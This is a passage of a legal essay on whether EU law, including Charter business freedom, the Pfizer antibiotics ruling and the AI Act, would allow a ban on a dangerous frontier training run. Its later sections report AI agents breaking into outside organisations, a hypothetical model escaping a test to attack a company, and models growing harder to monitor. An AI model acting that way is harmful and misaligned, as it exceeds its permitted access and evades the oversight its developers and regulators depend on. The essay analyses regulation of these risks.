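In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the pay-television company Sky had paid several million euros a year for the exclusive right to show Europa League football in Austria. The public broadcaster ORF had agreed to pay Sky €700 a minute for short clips to use in its news programmes. An EU directive limited the fee to the extra cost of giving ORF access to the signal. That cost was zero, so Sky had to provide the clips free.

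The Court ruled against Sky. It accepted that Article 16 includes the freedom to choose one's customers and set one's prices, but held that public authorities may subject business to "a broad range of interventions". The clips could last no more than 90 seconds, ORF could use them only in general news programmes, and they served the public's interest in information. Sky couldn't rely on Article 17 either, because it had bought the rights after the EU adopted the rule.

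Scarlet, a Belgian internet provider, had more success in *Scarlet Extended* (2011). A society that collects royalties for composers had persuaded a Belgian court to order Scarlet to stop its customers from sharing music files illegally. Scarlet would have had to monitor all its customers' traffic, at its own expense and for an unlimited time. The Court of Justice held that such an order would seriously infringe the company's freedom to conduct its business and would also threaten its customers' privacy and their freedom to exchange information.

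*Alemo-Herron* (2013) began when a London council handed its leisure services to a private company. The workers' contracts tied their pay to agreements between local councils and trade unions. Parkwood Leisure later took over the business and refused to pay a rise under a new agreement that it had no part in negotiating. The Court ruled for Parkwood, holding that binding a company indefinitely to agreements negotiated by others could damage the "very essence" of its freedom to conduct a business.

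In *AGET Iraklis* (2016), a Greek cement maker wanted to close a plant that employed 236 people. Greek law let the labour minister forbid mass dismissals after considering the labour market, the company's situation and the interests of the national economy, and the minister did so. The Court held that a state may in principle require permission for mass dismissals, but it rejected the Greek criteria. Protecting the national economy was a purely economic aim, which could not justify the restriction, and the other two criteria were so vague that no employer could tell when the minister would refuse.

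The companies that won faced burdens with no clear limit. Scarlet could not know how much it would have to spend, Parkwood did not know what pay rises others would agree, and AGET Iraklis could not predict the minister's decision. Sky, which lost, knew that it had to give up no more than 90 seconds of footage at a time.

All three wins also depended partly on other law. An EU directive already prohibited general monitoring of internet traffic, another governed what happens to workers when a business changes hands, and AGET Iraklis could rely on the freedom to set up business in other EU countries. The competing interests were royalties, wages or jobs, and none of the companies wanted to expose anyone to a risk of death. The Court is more willing to side with legislators when health is involved. In 2012 it upheld a rule that stopped a German wine cooperative from calling its low-acid wine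 "easily digestible", even if the description was true.

### An antibiotic in animal feed

The most useful European case for thinking about AI dates from before the Charter became binding. For decades, farmers had added small doses of antibiotics to feed to make livestock gain weight faster. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, banned four of these additives, including virginiamycin, of which Pfizer was the world's only producer.

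The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass the resistance to people, so that a related group of drugs would stop working in hospitals. Nobody had proved that this happened. According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the evidence looked weak at first. Denmark, which had already banned virginiamycin, relied on a report from its veterinary laboratory. But Danish doctors did not yet use the related drugs, and the laboratory conceded in the report that there was no acute threat. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence that resistance could spread, and the committee replied that it added nothing new.

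The Council went ahead anyway. Pfizer sued, arguing that the governments were seeking an impossible "zero risk" for political reasons. In 2002 the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, ruled against the company.

The judges relied on the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a danger to health before scientists have established how real or serious it is. But a ban can't rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", and nobody may demand zero risk. The authority must first have independent experts carry out the most thorough scientific assessment that time and the available data allow. Elected or politically accountable bodies then decide how much risk the public should bear. They may reject their experts' conclusion, but only if they give reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

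Pfizer lost because the Council met this standard. The Council had three studies that supported the link, and it had drawn on much of the committee's analysis while rejecting its conclusion. Resistance is practically irreversible once it has spread. The judges thought it reasonable to preserve as many antibiotics as possible, even though Pfizer argued that doctors could turn to newer ones. They also held that if an authority had to wait for the harm to occur, it could never use a principle meant to prevent that harm.

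The court went further in the companion case, *Alpharma*, because the scientific committee had given no opinion on the second additive, bacitracin zinc. The Council could still rely on what scientists knew about similar antibiotics and treat the whole class alike, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

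Segnana thinks the court was right to leave the decision to politicians, since scientists have no special authority over which risks a society should accept. A company can reasonably reply that the judges looked only for a "manifest error", so a government that picks the studies it likes will usually win. The duty to answer the experts with scientific reasons makes such selection harder but doesn't prevent it. The Council described its ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider, but the EU never lifted the ban, and in 2006 it banned the remaining antibiotic growth promoters too.

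### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest rules for developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that this threshold could miss smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure while catching large ones that few people depend on. The example run would probably exceed the threshold. If better methods brought a dangerous model below it, the European Commission could still classify the model as posing systemic risk.

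A company that markets such a model has four main duties beyond the paperwork required for every general-purpose model:

1. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
2. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks, which, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, include loss of control.
3. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
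4. It must protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025.

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. On 11 September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly mentioned recalls "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

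The usual penalty for non-compliance is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual sales, so a company that sells €50 billion a year would risk at most €1.5 billion. That may be enough to make a company withdraw a faulty product, but it is a weak deterrent to one that expects the example run to earn far more.

EU legislators considered Article 16 when writing these rules. In July 2026 they amended the Act to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. A recital (an introductory paragraph that explains a law but isn't itself a rule) in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes the bans as "justified interferences" with free expression and the freedom to conduct a business. It states that they meet the conditions in Article 52(1) because they are prescribed by law, protect other people's rights, respect the essence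 of business freedom and are proportionate. Judges don't have to accept this reasoning, but the legislators also kept the bans narrow. Companies may still develop the technical ability to generate such images, and the bans apply only when someone markets a system or uses it for the forbidden purpose.

### Models that never leave the company

That boundary works for image generators, whose harm comes from people using them, but not for the example run, which is dangerous before the company has marketed anything.

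The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. It also does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research. A company that trained a model in its own data centre and never released it could argue that it was not a "provider" and so owed none of the four duties.

In its guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run and expects companies to assess systemic risks throughout that life. If a company intends to sell the finished model, the Commission can therefore say that the company's duties start during training. This argument is weaker if the company has no plan to sell the model, or says it has none.

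A recital also limits the exception for internal use. A company's own model is exempt only if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and if the use doesn't affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its public products may not qualify, because that work may be essential to those products. The example run would not qualify, because it puts everyone's right to life at risk. But a recital can only guide judges in interpreting a rule and can't create a duty that the rule leaves out.

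Finally, the research exception does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If a model escapes from a test and attacks a real company, the Commission could argue that the exception no longer applies because the test has reached the real world. The developer could reply that the phrase describes trials deliberately conducted outside the laboratory, not accidents. The developer's reading fits the Act's wording better, although the Act's purpose favours the Commission.

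This dispute has now arisen in practice. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the Commission as a serious incident, but in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required the report.

### The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its new powers. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

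In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies being questioned about agents that had broken into outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the main topics were security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't escape.

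By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also describes an open letter from civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market. They point out that the strictest duties depend largely on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about, for example, how much computing power a company used.

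Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that as of 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers had objected in October that the research exception exempts testing from the Act. OpenAI can also point out that the Hugging Face breach happened in July, before the Commission could enforce the Act.

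If the Commission wins this dispute, companies will have to manage some of the danger from models they haven't released. Forbidding a training run would still go much further.

### A challenge to an order stopping the run

Suppose the Commission orders a European company not to start the example training run, and the company asks the EU's courts to annul the order under Article 16.

Article 52(1) requires any limit on a Charter right to be provided for by law, and the company's best argument would be that no law provides for this order. The Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model applies to models on the market, and this model doesn't exist yet. The Commission could rely instead on its power to make a company reduce a serious risk, and argue that not starting the run is the only measure that would work. That is true in the example, where the 1 in 100 chance remains after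 every precaution. But a court might well hold that a power to make companies reduce risks from their products doesn't include a power to forbid research. The company could then win without establishing a right to endanger the public, and the EU would only have to pass a clearer law to forbid the run.

Suppose a new law lets the Commission forbid any training run with at least a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone. The company would probably cite *Alemo-Herron* and argue that the law destroys the essence of its freedom to conduct a business, because training frontier models is its whole business. That argument is weak, since the company could still train any model below the threshold. The Commission's case is much stronger. The law protects other people's lives, its limit is precise, and no milder rule would remove the danger. The size of the risk is also known, whereas Pfizer lost the whole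 market for a product whose risk nobody could quantify.

A vaguer law would give the company a better chance. If the Commission could stop any run that was "contrary to the public interest", the company could argue, as AGET Iraklis did, that it could not know what officials would allow. The Commission could answer, as German judges did about the Kalkar reactor, that precise criteria go out of date. Publishing the tests a company has to pass and updating them regularly would be safer.

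The company would probably also lose if the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000,000, although it would have had a real chance of winning that case in Montana. EU authorities may decide what level of risk is acceptable, taking into account how severe and irreversible the harm would be, but they may not require zero risk. A law that banned every run with any imaginable chance of disaster would therefore be vulnerable, while one that set the limit at 1 in 10 million and gave scientific reasons for it would be much easier to defend.

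For a real training run, the Commission would need evidence rather than stipulated odds. The 2026 incidents would not be enough, because they provide little evidence about the risk of extinction. Under *Alpharma*, the Commission could rely on research on similar models without waiting for results from the one in question. That evidence would still support a pause for an independent evaluation better than a permanent ban. The company could fairly add that the antibiotics ban also started as an interim measure.

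An individual EU country might act first. If Germany required a licence for dangerous training runs, the company could cite the AI Act's opening recital, which describes the Act as preventing member states from adding their own restrictions on AI development. But this conflicts with the company's earlier argument that the run is research outside the Act, because it is hard to see how the Act could stop Germany from regulating something it doesn't cover. If the Act does cover the run, the Commission has a better claim to act against it.

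The company would also want the court to suspend the order during the case. Pfizer asked for this too, and the court's president refused in June 1999, holding that economic interests could not outweigh the protection of public health, according to the Court of First Instance's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999). Pfizer then waited more than three years for the judgment. An AI company could use its cluster for safer work during a wait that long, but the model it had wanted to train would be long out of date by the end.
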